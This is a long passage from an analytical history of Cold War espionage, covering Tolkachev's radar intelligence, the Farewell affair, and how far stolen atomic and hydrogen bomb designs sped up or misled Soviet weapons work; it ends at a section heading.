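A state can gain from a stolen design without building it. In the invented missile example, country B spent seven years copying A's seeker from the drawings. B could also have used the drawings to counter the seeker, by designing a flare that fools it, or to choose a direction for its next bomber, by deciding that it should fly too low for the missile to find.

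On this view, early theft is valuable mainly for countering a rival's weapon and for choosing the direction of one's own work. A state that wants to copy a weapon does best to wait for complete production plans, but one that wants to counter it gains most by seeing the design years before it enters service. After that, photographs, radio signals and captured examples can provide a good deal of the same information. Even a preliminary design can reveal a radar's blind spots, although the owner may correct them before production. Choosing a direction may take even less detail. Knowing that a rival is close to a new weapon, as Stalin did before Truman hinted at the atomic bomb at Potsdam, can be enough to make a country reorder its priorities.

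### Tolkachev and the Soviet radars

The clearest example is a theft by the United States. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on CIA files to describe the case of Adolf Tolkachev, a leading systems designer at a Moscow institute that developed military radars. Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief in January 1977. On 1 January 1979 he finally met a CIA officer and handed over 91 pages of notes containing formulas, diagrams and exact specifications. He later supplied hundreds of rolls of film, many of them shot at home during his lunch break.

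Much of this material concerned systems not yet in service, including test results for new aircraft radars and progress reports on aiming systems for aircraft still in development. The Washington Post's *How a ‘billion dollar spy’ stole Soviet secrets* (2015) reports that one delivery in June 1980 included documents on a new Soviet airborne warning aircraft and on missiles and fighters that the Soviet Union planned to deploy by 1990. CIA evaluators wrote that they had previously understood Soviet surface-to-air missiles in such detail only years after deployment.

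Military officials told a CIA seminar in May 1979 that the information had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". An evaluation quoted by the Washington Post describes this work as the development of American countermeasures, which the material had shortened by at least 18 months, and by as much as five years for one Soviet system. At the CIA's request, the Air Force estimated the savings in research and development at about $2 billion, before it had seen the film from June 1980.

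No published calculation supports the $2 billion estimate, and its date is uncertain. Dujmovic's (2016) review of David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* dates it to mid-1980 in one place and 1982 in another. The officials who praised the material also wanted more of it, so they had some reason to exaggerate, but less than someone defending a budget in public, because they were writing in secret for colleagues.

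The programmes that changed are better evidence than the estimates. According to Royden, the Defense Department told the CIA in a December 1979 memo, less than a year after the first meeting, that Tolkachev's reports had led the Air Force to reverse its plans for a new fighter's multimillion-dollar electronics package. This may be the $70 million radar that The Washington Post says underwent a 180-degree turnabout. Neither account names the aircraft or explains the change, but both attribute it to Tolkachev.

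Keeler, a Naval Reserve captain who spent several months with the Air Force while it checked the material, describes in *Verifying Tolkachev* how such changes came about. An officer with a doctorate and an electronic warfare laboratory in his house led the analysis, and he sometimes built hardware from the stolen blueprints. The Air Force did this copying only to find out what it had to defeat. The officer took his conclusions to the Air Force's head of materiel and had contracts altered. If a contractor was adding more improvements than the Soviet equipment called for, he cut the work back. Keeler puts the procurement savings at more than a billion dollars.

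The information also stayed useful for a long time. In a July 1980 memo, the CIA estimated that it would keep its value for at least eight to ten years even if the Soviet Union discovered the theft, because Soviet engineers would need that long to design, test and deploy replacements. Tolkachev also reported on some of the replacements. The Soviet Union had to re-equip the MiG-25 after a Soviet pilot flew one to Japan in 1976, and Tolkachev gave the CIA details of the new technology.

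The KGB arrested him in the first half of 1985, about seven years after he passed his first pages of intelligence. It had probably learned of him from Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA had dismissed in 1983. The arrest ended the supply of intelligence, but an American task force kept using the material until about 1990.

Using stolen designs to counter a weapon still takes resources, though different ones from those needed to copy it. The United States needed people who understood Soviet radars, not factories that could make them. By March 1980 the CIA had a translation backlog that would have taken three more translators and eight clerks seven to eight weeks to clear. Keeler recalls being unable to suggest a name when an Air Force general asked whether anyone else could match the officer who led the analysis.

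The effect in combat is harder to establish. Hoffman notes that American fighters shot down 39 Iraqi aircraft in 1991 without a loss, and Dujmovic agrees that Tolkachev's information was one of many reasons. Pilot training, numbers and the state of the Iraqi air force presumably mattered too, so we can't tell from the score how much the information contributed.

### The Farewell affair

A state that lets stolen information direct its research also gives its rival a way to misdirect that research. The Soviet Union ran this risk because its ministries listed the Western technology they wanted, and in 1981 one of the people who evaluated the results was working for France.

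Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, photographed 4,000 documents about the work of Line X, the KGB branch that collected Western technology. They included summaries of what Line X had obtained and what it still lacked. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981, and the CIA soon had the documents. Gus Weiss, an economist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, was among the first Americans to read them. Weiss recalls in *Duping the Soviets* that Line X had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requirements, and that much of Soviet research seemed to depend on Western work.

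The documents had the same kind of value as Tolkachev's, although they were not weapon designs. They listed what Soviet designers wanted to steal, which showed what they could not yet make. The documents helped to shape American policy within eighteen months. Weiss credits them with the emphasis on preventing technology loss in a directive that Reagan approved in January 1983. The United States also warned its allies, who expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

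In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the United States use the list more aggressively by supplying Line X with the items it was looking for, altered to look genuine on arrival and fail later. By Weiss's account, Casey and Reagan both approved, and the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies. Altered chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth and tactical aircraft.

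Weiss was a participant, but he was also describing the success of his own idea, and he names none of the factories or weapons affected. His claim about misleading information has some support. According to Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers*, Aviation Week reported in 1986 that the Pentagon had been falsifying technical data on microchips and stealth aircraft for more than two years. But that report concerned publicly available data, so it does not confirm that anyone fed altered chips or plans to Soviet spies.

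Claims about the effect of such deception need even more caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reports that four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that faked data from Reagan's missile defence programme had helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. The officials might have known what the Pentagon faked but were poorly placed to know why the Soviet Union spent the money.

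### The pipeline explosion

The best-known story about the Farewell affair is probably false. In February 2004 a newspaper column carried by the Taipei Times (2004) credited Weiss with a CIA sabotage campaign that had caused a huge explosion in Siberia. Thomas Reed, who had also served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, gave the details in a book published a month later. He wrote that the CIA had planted faulty software in the controls of a Soviet gas pipeline, and that the software had raised the pressure until the pipe burst in the summer of 1982, in a blast visible from space.

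Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB in the region at the time, told The Moscow Times in *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast* that there was an explosion, but in April. He said a government commission blamed the builders, who had not weighted the pipe down in marshy ground or allowed for changes in temperature. The pipe rose, expanded in the sun and snapped when the night turned cold. The pipeline supplied a Russian industrial city and was not part of the export line to Western Europe. Pchelintsev had a strong reason to deny that the CIA had fooled the KGB, but his account is specific and explains the blast without sabotage.

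American accounts also count against the story. Weiss lists flawed turbines among his successes but mentions neither software nor an explosion, which would be strange omissions if the story were true. There was also little time to write the software, get it to the KGB and have Soviet engineers install it, because Weiss spoke to Casey in January 1982, three months before the April blast or about six before the summer one Reed describes. Dujmovic, a former CIA historian, calls the story a "persistent myth". He says officials discussed such action until 1986 but never made a decision, largely for ethical reasons. If he means all sabotage of pipeline equipment, he also contradicts Weiss's claim about the turbines.

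### The cost of following a rival

Planted designs can do harm even if the thief discovers them. Weiss told Casey that the operation would succeed even if a double agent exposed it, because the Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected. They would have to test each item or throw good material away. Another KGB veteran told The Moscow Times that the service checked its secret purchases thoroughly, which would have caught some faults but also taken time.

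The CIA had a similar problem with Tolkachev. It suspected that the KGB had sent him, and it ignored or refused his approaches for over a year before an officer telephoned him in March 1978. Even after the CIA began meeting him, American analysts had to compare his reports with satellite photographs and intercepted communications. Everything they could check matched, but his most valuable reports described systems that no satellite had photographed. For those, the analysts had to rely on his record or, as Keeler describes, build the hardware.

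Benjamin Fischer, another former CIA historian, has argued that Tolkachev was a KGB deception, partly because the institute was too far from Tolkachev's home for him to photograph documents there at lunchtime. Dujmovic rejects the theory and notes that Hoffman, who knew Moscow well, showed that the trip was easy. The theory also requires the KGB to have given away a great deal of accurate information about its own air defences to pass along whatever was false.

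Stolen plans can mislead a thief even without deliberate deception, because the owner may be wrong too. Early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb reached Soviet scientists before the Americans had a workable design. Weiss claims that the Soviet space shuttle was a design NASA had rejected, although his only source is a conversation with the head of NASA. A thief who takes early plans may never learn that the owner later abandoned them, especially if the spy has lost access by then.

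### Telling this gain from the others

If warning and direction are the main gain, the thief's countermeasures, priorities or timetable should change soon after the material arrives, whether or not a copy appears. If stolen designs close the gap, the thief should field its own version sooner or more cheaply. Those who think that drawings do not give a thief the ability to build the design expect a late or poor copy, but they have no reason to expect a late or poor jammer.

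Timing alone is weak evidence that a theft influenced a decision, because the thief may be reacting to something it read in a newspaper. If country B ordered flares in 2005, a year after country A had shown its missile at an air show, the stolen drawings might have made no difference. A historian needs a document that links the decision to the theft, such as the Defense Department's memo of December 1979. The public record probably makes copying look more important than it was, because such documents usually stay secret for decades while anyone can photograph a copied aircraft.

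The Soviet ministries' reports fit this view less well than Tolkachev's case does. In those reports, Western material improved far more projects than it started or redirected, although the counts do not measure importance, and one redirected missile programme could matter more than many improved components. The difference between the two cases may also reflect which country was ahead. Tolkachev's documents revealed how far Soviet weapons development lagged behind that of the United States, according to a review of Hoffman's book in The Washington Times (2015), so the United States had little reason to copy Soviet radars. A country that is behind needs the weapon itself as well as a defence against it, and jamming cannot substitute for some weapons, such as the atomic bomb.

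## How much time the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union

Soviet spies in Britain and the United States began reporting on the Western atomic bomb project in 1941. Soviet engineers built their first bomb to an American design and exploded it on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

In 1945, many Western officers and politicians were convinced that a Soviet bomb would take much longer than it did, according to The New York Review of Books. The error in the American forecasts is a poor measure of the time the spies saved, because it came largely from underestimating how much uranium the Soviets would have. Reed and Kramish (1996) explain in *Trinity at Dubna*, a report on a reunion of Soviet bomb veterans, that Americans thought a Soviet bomb was decades away because the Soviet Union had so little uranium. Soviet geologists then found 50 deposits.

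### What the spies sent

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. Uranium-235 does this, but it makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Separating it from the rest, uranium-238, takes enormous plants because the two are chemically almost identical. A country can instead run a reactor on natural uranium, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium also works in a bomb, and chemists can extract it because it is a different element.

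Soviet physicists understood part of this before the war. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had worked out the conditions for a chain reaction, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that one of their unpublished papers estimated how much material a bomb would need. But Soviet physicists did not yet know about plutonium and regarded uranium-238 as useless for a bomb. Their research stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941.

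The first important reports came from Britain that summer and autumn. According to *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples* (Zhang, 2023), a history based on published Soviet archives, they included a British government committee's conclusion that a uranium bomb was feasible, estimates of its power, an account of how to separate uranium-235 by diffusion and the news that Britain meant to build a bomb factory.

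Historians disagree about who supplied the committee's papers. Shamberg, in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), names the diplomat Donald Maclean. Haynes, in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), names John Cairncross. Cairncross seems more likely because he was secretary to the minister who supervised the British project.

For more than a year the reports had little effect. An official in the NKVD, the forerunner of the KGB, suggested asking leading physicists to assess them, but Lavrenti Beria, who ran the NKVD, feared a quarrel with Britain and shelved the idea. Stalin suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to draw resources away from the war. Beria had a summary ready for Stalin in March 1942 but, according to Zhang, did not send it until October. On 28 September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume. Igor Kurchatov,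 who would soon be the project's scientific director, became the first nuclear specialist to analyse the material two months later, when the main British report was fourteen months old.

The Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on uranium fission and concluded, without help from spies, that the work had become secret. He wrote to officials and finally to Stalin, but his letters were not decisive. When the GRU asked the Academy of Sciences about a uranium bomb in 1942, the Academy replied that it did not expect one during the war. Without the spies, the government would probably have waited longer to restart uranium research.

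The reports on plutonium and reactors had a quicker effect. Soviet intelligence learned of plutonium in late 1942, and in March 1943 Kurchatov wrote that a reactor might produce it for a bomb. He asked the NKVD for more information and made his own calculations to check what it sent.

Before the war, Soviet physicists had settled on a reactor that used enriched uranium and ordinary water. They could not have run it until separation plants produced the fuel. In the first half of 1943 spies reported that a reactor in Chicago had run on natural uranium and graphite. In July Kurchatov told the government that foreign results had transformed the Soviet programme, which now gave priority to reactors that used graphite or heavy water. A year later the GRU supplied drawings, test records and a handbook of measurements from the Chicago work.

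Information about the bomb itself came mainly from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had become a British subject, moved there in 1944 and worked on the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, offered to help Soviet intelligence while visiting home that autumn.

In early 1945 the spies' reports began to describe implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium inwards. Soviet scientists had been studying the gun method, which fires one piece of material into another and suits uranium-235 but not plutonium. The spies also reported the bomb's approximate weight and expected power before the first American test on 16 July 1945.

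Soviet scientists received a detailed bomb design from Fuchs in the second half of 1945. By then the Americans had tested the design in New Mexico and used it at Nagasaki, so the Soviet Union had the plan of a weapon known to work. Fuchs kept supplying information from Britain until 1949.

### How Kurchatov used the reports

Kurchatov received all the intelligence on the bomb. With special permission, he could pass parts of it to Khariton, the chief designer, and a few other leaders of the project. He could not tell the others how he knew what to try, so he guided them by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas in seminars, as the historian David Holloway told the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The physicists then did the research themselves.

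He also had the reports checked, because he feared they might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists. Even honest reports could be wrong, because nobody had exploded a bomb before July 1945 and every American figure for its power until then came from calculation. Soviet specialists did extensive experiments and calculations before they accepted Fuchs's scheme as authentic.

Checking the stolen work reduced the time saved, since the project had to repeat some of it. But the checking also taught Soviet scientists how the bomb worked, which they needed to know to build it.

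The secrecy has also made the history harder to write. At the 1996 reunion, speaker after speaker said they had worked without foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish asked how the speakers could have known, since only one or two people received the information and seemed like geniuses because they always guessed right. Most designers learned only in the 1990s that they had been following an American design. Their recollections are therefore better evidence of how much work they did than of how many dead ends Kurchatov steered them away from.

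### Why the first test used a copy

The bombing of Hiroshima changed the Soviet bomb project far more than any spy's report. In April 1944 Kurchatov's laboratory had only 74 employees, 25 of them scientists. Even in the summer of 1945, with the first American test approaching, Soviet leaders felt no urgency. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee that had priority in getting the country's people, factories and money.

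Stalin and Beria wanted the first bomb to follow the American design. They did not fully trust Soviet scientists to invent one that worked, and Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly for blackmail or even attack. A proven design reduced the risk of public or private humiliation, and the danger to the people working on the project. Veterans of the project said that Beria had a list of them in order of importance, and that he would give those at the top the highest honours if the test succeeded and have them shot if it failed.

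Khariton defended the decision in 1992, telling a Russian newspaper that "our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American" and that any other course would have been inadmissible at the time. He and Yuri Smirnov, a younger weapons designer who became a historian of the project, argued that national safety and the scientists' responsibility for the first test ruled out taking a risk.

Beria was still worried after the explosion. He telephoned a physicist who had watched an American test at Bikini Atoll in 1946 and asked whether the Soviet one looked the same and whether Kurchatov was bluffing. A copy suited Beria because he could not judge the physics but could compare the result with something he knew had worked.

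Soviet scientists already had their own bomb design. They began experiments on it in spring 1948 but had to slow down while they finished the copy of the American bomb. In 1949 four of them reported that calculations and experiments showed their design was better than the American one. The Soviet Union tested it on 24 September 1951. According to Khariton and Smirnov, whom Shamberg quotes, this bomb weighed nearly half as much as the copy and was twice as powerful. Reed and Kramish put its weight at two thirds of the copy's, but agree about the power and add that it used much less plutonium and uranium.

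The copy therefore gave the Soviet Union an early test rather than a good weapon. The laboratory built some copies in 1950 but took them apart and stored them instead of giving them to the armed forces. The plant's first production copies did not pass inspection until December 1951, three months after the better bomb had exploded, and they were already obsolete. The stolen design may have made the first explosion happen a good deal sooner, but copying it may even have delayed an efficient weapon, although building the copy also gave the designers practice.

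### What participants and historians estimated

In November 1950, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950). He reasoned that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and Fuchs "knew all about it".

Dean was well placed to judge what Fuchs had known, but much less able to judge what the Soviet Union had needed. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway (1996) notes that the United States had very little information about the Soviet project in the late 1940s. Dean's estimate also covers only Fuchs, not the British reports of 1941 or the other spies.

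Drawing on Soviet sources, Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That implies that spying saved roughly one and a half to three years. He thought the saving was no larger because the country already had strong physicists and chemists, who had made much progress before the war. Kirkus Reviews (1994) nevertheless summarised the book as confirming that the Soviet Union had depended heavily on espionage.

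Retired intelligence officers made much larger claims after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pavel Sudoplatov, a former lieutenant general, and Leonid Kvasnikov, who had run scientific intelligence, said that the country owed its nuclear weapons mainly to stolen material. Some officers called themselves the bomb's true fathers. They were arguing about credit and did not say when the scientists would have finished without their help.

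Khariton and Smirnov (1993), in *The Khariton version*, rejected the claim that spies rather than physicists had been responsible for the bomb. In a lecture summarised in *Soviet scientists speak out* (1993), they pointed to what Soviet physicists had achieved before 1941 and argued that a country could not use stolen papers without trained people and an industrial base. They too did not estimate how many years espionage had saved.

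The quarrel was bitter partly because of what it implied about Russia. Holloway saw behind it the broader question of whether Russian scientists had made a real contribution or whether their country would always have to steal or borrow from the West. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than it seemed. Khariton admitted that the first bomb was a copy, and in 1994 he and Smirnov wrote that intelligence had played an outstanding role in guaranteeing the first test's success. The Russian Foreign Intelligence Service called its predecessors' role subsidiary.

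Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in London during the war, took a middle position at the 1996 reunion. He said that intelligence had saved time, but only because competent scientists could interpret it. He added that his service had found it almost impossible to steal the practical details of metallurgy, weapon manufacture and reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel). Barkovsky had reason to praise his old service, so what he said about its limits deserves some weight.

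Shamberg reports a narrower estimate from several publications that the American design saved a year of work. This refers to the designers' work, so it would have brought the test forward by a year only if everyone else was waiting for the designers.

### What set the date

A test requires a finished design and enough plutonium, so whichever comes later sets the date. The table follows both through the project.

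| Date | Bomb material | Bomb design |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 1945 | German uranium reaches the Soviet Union | Scientists receive the American scheme |
| June 1946 | Physicists are still waiting for uranium | Government asks for experimental bombs by September 1947 |
| December 1946 | Research reactor starts in Moscow | Design continues |
| June 1948 | Production reactor starts in the Urals | Design continues, with a new deadline of March 1949 |
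| January 1949 | Production reactor stops for two months of repairs | Designers solve the last main problems |
| End of June 1949 | Plants have made enough plutonium for one bomb | Component tests continue |
| 29 August 1949 | First test | First test |

On these dates, the design was finished about five months before the plutonium was ready. Suppose Soviet designers working alone would have needed an extra year and finished in January 1950. The plutonium would still have been ready in June 1949, so the test would have slipped by only seven months. Two extra years of design work would have delayed it by nineteen months. If the designers had needed less than five extra months, the stolen design would have saved no time.

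This calculation may understate how much time the design saved. Engineers tested the bomb's components from January to August 1949. If they needed all of that time, earlier plutonium would not have brought the explosion forward, and a year's delay in the design would have delayed it by a year. The government's deadline of March 1949 suggests that the engineers could have finished sooner if the plutonium had been ready, but deadlines on this project had slipped before. Saving a year of design work therefore probably brought the explosion forward by seven to twelve months.

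The plutonium in turn required uranium and a production reactor. In 1945 the Soviet Union had about five tons of uranium, but Kurchatov's research reactor needed about 45. Soviet specialists found the rest in Germany. Reed and Kramish estimate that this captured uranium saved perhaps a year. The production reactor needed another 150 tons. Soviet mines yielded only 66 tons in 1947, while mines in Eastern Europe supplied 209. Stalin seems to have understood the problem, since the director of the Central Asian mines recalled him saying that Kurchatov had promised a bomb in about five years if he had the uranium.

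Industrial skill also affected the date of the test, and the spies could supply little of it. The chemists who designed the reprocessing method expected it to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million, but at first it achieved a factor of only 860, and they had to redevelop it from scratch. Liya Sokhina, a young chemist at the plant who swept plutonium dust from the rafters after fires, recalled that only 40 percent of the metal survived fabrication. A factory that wasted less would have had enough for a bomb sooner. Unlike the problems with the design, these problems directly delayed the test, which fits the view that drawings alone do not give a country the ability to build a weapon.

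The Soviet Union took 32 months from its first chain reaction to its first bomb test, compared with 31 for the United States. Since the Americans had to invent the bomb in that time and the Soviet Union did not, the similarity suggests that plutonium production determined the pace in both countries. But Soviet industry was weaker and had just been through a devastating war, so the similarity could also mean that the stolen information made up for that weakness.

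### What the choice of route saved

If the first Soviet bomb had to wait for plutonium, the most valuable information was whatever sped up plutonium production. In that case, the 1943 reports on plutonium and graphite reactors probably mattered more than the description of the bomb.

The Soviet Union also pursued a bomb made from uranium-235 instead of plutonium. According to Zhang, one of its separation plants reached weapons grade in December 1950 and another in 1951. Going by those dates, the Soviet Union would have waited about eighteen months longer for its material if it had relied on uranium-235. The real delay would have been shorter, because the government had given plutonium priority and would otherwise have put more people and money into separation. But the spies had helped with separation too, so without any stolen information the plants might have reached weapons grade later.

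The reports also prevented at least one mistake. A running reactor produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Intelligence sources warned Kurchatov about this, and when the production reactor started in 1948, it had enough margin to overcome the effect. Without the warning, engineers might have had to find the cause and alter a reactor they had already built, which would have delayed the test.

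Much of this information soon became public, however. A few days after Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies in translation by the end of 1945, and the project's scientists used it as a textbook. The report described the plutonium route and the graphite reactors, though not implosion. So even without spies, Kurchatov would have learned of the best route no more than about two and a half years later than he did.

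Those years were worth less than they seem, because the wartime project was small and had almost no uranium. But by the end of 1945 Soviet industry had made its first pure uranium metal and learned to produce graphite clean enough for a reactor. The early start may also explain how the Soviet Union got the German uranium. The team that searched for it in May 1945 included Khariton and another physicist from the bomb project. If the government had ignored the spies and waited for Hiroshima, the other Allies might have taken the uranium before it sent anyone to look.

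Adding the time saved on materials to the time saved on design would overstate the total, because the two kinds of work ran in parallel. Suppose that without espionage the plutonium would have come a year later, in June 1950. If the designers had needed an extra year, they would still have finished before the plutonium was ready, and the theft would have saved one year in total. If they had needed two extra years, the test would have been delayed until early 1951, and the theft would have saved about nineteen months.

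Both results fall within Dean's range, and the larger one is also at the lower end of Holloway's. The greatest uncertainty is how long Soviet scientists would have taken to discover implosion and make it work. Their own 1951 bomb does not settle this, because they designed it after studying the American one.

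## Whether stolen hydrogen bomb ideas helped or misled Soviet scientists

Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of an atomic bomb that the United States tested successfully in July 1945. He also supplied plans for a hydrogen bomb that the United States had not built and that would not have worked as described. American physicists found this out only in 1950, so neither Fuchs nor the Soviet scientists who read his papers in 1948 knew the design was wrong.

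A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to start fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. Its fuels include deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The physicist Edward Teller, who led the early American research, hoped that fusion would start at one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium and spread through the rest. This design became known as the classical Super. It was appealing because adding more deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted (Wellerstein and Geist, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, 2017).

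Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the Super's failure in a secret history, *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952). According to Bethe, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated in 1950 that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Enrico Fermi then found that fusion would probably not spread through pure deuterium at all.

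The fullest account of what the Soviet Union did with the idea comes from German Goncharov, a physicist who notes in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that he joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1952. He worked largely from a presidential archive that Holloway describes as closed to foreign scholars. Goncharov helped develop the bomb whose origins he was investigating, so he had some reason to favour Soviet originality. But according to his documents, spies started the programme.

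### The first reports

Most of the intelligence that reached Moscow in 1945 only mentioned American interest in a "superbomb", but a September report included parts of the theory of the classical Super. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, it gave Soviet physicists their first data on tritium's unusual properties, three and a half years before anyone published them. Another report that year described a bomb in which one atomic explosion would compress and set off a second charge, but gave no clue how.

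Soviet scientists could think of fusion without help from spies. That same September the physicist Yakov Frenkel suggested to Kurchatov that an atomic explosion could start fusion. Frenkel did not know that Kurchatov already had reports of American work on the idea. In October The Times of London quoted the physicist Marcus Oliphant as saying that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was now possible.

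Beria had an envoy question the physicist Niels Bohr, who had just returned to Denmark from the United States. Bohr thought a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". His answer strengthened the project leaders' view that the atomic bomb should come first, but it did not convince them that they could ignore the reports. In December 1945 they ordered only some measurements of fusion reactions. Six months later a small group of theorists under Yakov Zeldovich began to study whether a bomb like the Super could work. The Soviet version became known as the Tube.

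Fuchs had left Los Alamos in June 1946 and was working in Britain when he met the Soviet intelligence officer Aleksandr Feklisov in London on 28 September 1947. The first of Feklisov's ten questions was about the superbomb. Fuchs told him that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved around the beginning of 1946 that it would work. Fuchs did not know whether the Americans had started to build one. Feklisov was not a physicist and could report the details only very roughly.

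### The papers of March 1948

At his next meeting with Feklisov, on 13 March 1948, Fuchs handed over documents, so the technical content no longer depended on Feklisov's understanding. The documents described the classical Super in detail, along with a new way to ignite it that Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had devised in 1946. They contained calculations indicating that the igniter would work, but no proof of the assumption that fusion would then spread through the main body of deuterium.

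The Ministry of State Security sent a translation to Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, on 20 April. The three leaders took the papers as direct evidence that the United States might be making major advances. But Fuchs was describing work from 1946, and Los Alamos had since cut back its research on large fusion weapons. Bethe recalled that after the summer of 1947 no idea seemed to offer great and immediate promise, and the laboratory needed its few scientists to improve atomic bombs.

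Beria asked Kurchatov, Khariton and another official for proposals within days. On 10 June 1948 the government issued two decrees based on their advice. One ordered the weapons laboratory, KB-11, to find out by June 1949 whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. The other gave the Physics Institute of the Academy of Sciences 48 hours to create a group of theorists under Igor Tamm. It also ordered better living conditions for the scientists, including a separate room for Andrei Sakharov, a 27-year-old member of the group.

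Tamm's group was supposed to check and refine Zeldovich's calculations for the Tube. While doing so in September and October 1948, Sakharov thought of a different bomb, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. He called it the *sloika*, after a layered pastry, and English-speaking historians usually call it the layer cake. Another member of the group, Vitaly Ginzburg, soon proposed a better fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium.

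Sakharov could not have taken the layer cake design from Fuchs. Teller invented a similar design, the Alarm Clock, only at the end of August 1946, two and a half months after Fuchs left Los Alamos. Sakharov and the rest of Tamm's group were also not allowed to read intelligence material. Stolen work did influence the layer cake in another way. In June 1949 Sakharov visited KB-11 and saw the layout of the first Soviet atomic bomb, a copy of the American one. According to Goncharov, this encouraged Tamm's group to concentrate on a spherical bomb that ordinary explosives would compress.

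The Soviet government did not decide to build a hydrogen bomb until 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after President Truman publicly ordered American work on the weapon to continue. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that the decree covered both designs but gave priority to the layer cake. Truman's announcement therefore prompted the decision to build, although the stolen papers had already started an organised study.

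The Soviet Union tested the layer cake, which an aircraft could carry, on 12 August 1953. It released energy equal to about 400 kilotons of TNT, twenty times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. American experts have often denied that it was a true hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist note that fusion supplied only about 20 percent of its energy, but add that the same was true of the first large American hydrogen device. The layer cake was limited instead by its ordinary explosives, which could not compress the fuel enough to make a much bigger bomb practical.

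### How long the Tube lasted

Zeldovich's group kept working on the Tube throughout this period. KB-11 decided to abandon it only in December 1953, and the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons gave final approval early in 1954, after seven and a half years of research. By then theorists at five institutes had contributed to the analysis, and two of the groups had proved that fusion would not spread through the deuterium.

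It is harder to say how much of this time the theft wasted. American scientists had worked on the same design for years on their own, so Soviet scientists might have made the same mistake without the intelligence. But the intelligence gave them extra reasons to persist. Fuchs had told Feklisov that the design was essentially proven, and Khariton took the 1948 papers to mean that long American research had firmly established its basic features.

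Fuchs could not report the calculations that discredited the Super, because the British arrested him at the beginning of February 1950 and the calculations came later that year. Even if he had remained free, he might not have heard about them, since he had lost touch with the American programme in 1946. The Soviet Union had a detailed account of the original idea but no comparable account of why the Americans gave it up, and it needed about three more years to reach the same conclusion.

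Besides the Tube, the Soviets pursued a dead end that was entirely their own. In November 1953 the government ordered a more powerful layer cake because Sakharov had, in Goncharov's word, "imprudently" promised one after the August test. The design soon proved disappointing, but the order stayed in force and took up the theorists' time until July 1955.

### The most valuable idea

Fuchs's igniter contained the principle that later made large hydrogen bombs practical. An exploding atomic bomb gives off intense radiation, and a surrounding case can confine this radiation long enough for it to compress fusion fuel separate from the bomb. Fuchs and von Neumann wanted to use the effect only to ignite the classical Super. The Soviet Union therefore received the principle in March 1948, but as part of the wrong bomb design.

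Khariton could not follow some of the remarks about the igniter when he assessed the papers that May. According to his report of 17 December 1950, Zeldovich's theorists had since found that the shock of an atomic explosion should be enough to ignite the fuel without help from radiation. They made this arrangement their main design because it was simpler, and kept Fuchs's version as a backup without doing any calculations on it.

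That decision made sense if the aim was to ignite the Tube. The theorists had an igniter that seemed to work, so they had no reason to study a more complicated alternative. They could have discovered the wider use of radiation only by doing calculations that the project did not seem to need.

American scientists did study the igniter, partly by chance. They chose a version of it for a test in May 1951, although Bethe wrote that many at Los Alamos had preferred another scheme. Preparing for the test made them think about how radiation travels and how fusion fuel behaves under great compression. Around the start of 1951, Ulam separately suggested using one atomic bomb to compress a second charge. Teller proposed using radiation to compress it, and the two men described the principle in a joint report in March. Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in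 the Soviet Union*, points out that the United States had by then possessed Fuchs's idea for five years.

Soviet scientists took six years to use the idea after receiving it, only slightly longer than its inventors took. Both countries had physicists who could follow the calculation, but they were slow to use the idea because they were trying to solve a different problem.

### Who could read the stolen papers

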